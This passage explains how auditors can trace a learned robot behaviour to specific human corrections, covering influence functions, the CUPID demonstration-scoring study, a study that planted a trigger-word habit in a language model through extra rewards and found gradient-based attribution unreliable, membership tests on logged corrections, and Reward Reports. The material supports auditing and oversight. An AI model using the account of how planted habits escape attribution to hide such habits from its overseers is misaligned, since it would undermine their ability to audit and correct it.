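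An auditor who looks only at recent sessions could therefore miss the source of a behavior. She should check what is still in the buffer, including corrections from people who no longer work with the robot. She can test a suspicion on a copy of the robot by deleting one person's corrections from the buffer and continuing to train on the rest.

### Estimating the influence of a single correction

Repeating the training without each correction in turn would take far too long for a large log. An *influence function* estimates the result without any retraining. If $f$ is the quantity the auditor cares about, $\theta$ the weights, $\ell(z;\theta)$ the training loss on example $z$ and $n$ the number of examples, removing $z$ changes $f$ by approximately

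$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta).$$

The last factor gives the direction the weights would move to fit the example less well. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss over all $n$ examples and measures how strongly the data as a whole constrain the weights. The first gradient converts the weight change into a change in $f$.

Suppose a simple policy learns a single steering angle by minimizing half the squared error over ten recorded angles, so it steers at their average. Nine of the angles are 20 degrees right and one, from the evening operator, is 8 degrees left, so the average is 17.2 degrees right. The formula predicts that removing the evening operator's angle would shift the average to the right by (17.2 + 8)/10, or about 2.5 degrees. The true shift is 2.8 degrees.

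In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find which demonstrations make a robot succeed or fail. They ran the trained robot 25 times on each real task and marked each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in these runs, they estimated how much each demonstration had raised or lowered that action's probability. They multiplied these estimates by the run's mark and averaged over the runs to give each demonstration a score for its effect on success.

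One test resembles the yellow-light problem. A robot had to pull a book off a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with a particular background color. Against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when this made the upper book fall, and it succeeded 44% of the time. CUPID traced the failures to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background. After the researchers retrained the robot on demonstrations selected using CUPID's scores, it succeeded 84% of the time.

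This worked because the motion and the background sometimes appeared in other combinations, so removing some demonstrations could balance the rest. In the warehouse, the worker and the light appear together in every correction, so removing corrections from the log would not separate them. An auditor could still adapt the method by giving +1 to every test run where the robot avoids an empty, lit aisle and −1 to every run where it doesn't. The scores would then estimate which corrections taught the robot to do this.

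Agia and colleagues note that calculating the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy, that the scores can be noisy with few runs, and that their selection method does not account for how demonstrations interact. The formula also assumes one fixed dataset and does not account for the order of the data, which is a problem for an agent that keeps learning. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) therefore estimates the influence of experiences only within a single round of reinforcement learning, and *RL-IF* (2026) extends this to several rounds. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) uses influence functions to select robot demonstrations, and *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses them to detect labelers' biases in the preference data used to train reward models.

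A test with a known cause gives reason to be careful with such estimates. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used extra rewards to strengthen a language model's habit of answering one made-up word with another. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the responses that earned the extra reward made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect, so retraining could clearly identify the cause.

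Estimates from gradients did much worse. They picked out the training steps that contained the rewarded responses at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking the steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the habit, did about as well. Among the early steps, no method was meaningfully better than picking at random, because the software stored only one gradient for all the responses in a step. When Nautiyal scored responses separately, the results changed with the training seed, and in one case they changed just because the same model had generated a new set of responses. An auditor should therefore compare any such estimate with a ranking by gradient size alone, and repeat it with several seeds.

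### Personal data and Reward Reports

A log that can be used to answer these questions also contains a lot of personal data, such as who was working at a given time and how often each person disagreed with the robot. The policy may also reveal whose corrections it was trained on. Pathak and Krishna tested whether the arm's policy fitted a user's logged corrections better than new corrections from the same user, which would suggest that it had trained on the logged ones. With partial corrections, the test scored 0.59 for the user to be removed, where 0.5 means no trace, and replay without that user lowered the score to about 0.5. With takeovers, there was no trace even before the user was removed.

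Storing less would protect people better but limit what an auditor can do. The training logs in Nautiyal's experiment held only hashes, short codes calculated from a text, which can't be recovered from them. Nautiyal had to generate new responses to score them individually, and nobody could replay such a log.

Developers can at least keep a record of their own decisions, which doesn't require data about individual operators. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that developers update throughout the life of a system that keeps learning. Its six sections cover basic details, what the system should optimize, whom it affects, how it works, how the developers evaluate it and how they will maintain it. In the document, developers describe how they collect, filter and reweight the training data, and how often they retrain. The maintenance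 section lists events that should prompt a new review, such as a safety metric leaving its permitted range, and includes a changelog of what the developers changed, when and why.

Gilbert and colleagues give the example of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta designed to improve through users' feedback and released in 2022. Its Reward Report includes questions such as how often Meta will retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who can veto its public operation.

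A Reward Report can't show which correction taught the warehouse robot to avoid the light, because it describes the system's design rather than individual corrections. But it could record that the developers discarded runs without corrections, so an auditor would know that the robot may never have trained on a lit, empty aisle. The developers could also keep the report after a removal request, when they have to delete the log. They might then note in the changelog that they removed one operator's corrections, whether they used replay or one-pass retraining, and which behaviours they checked afterward.
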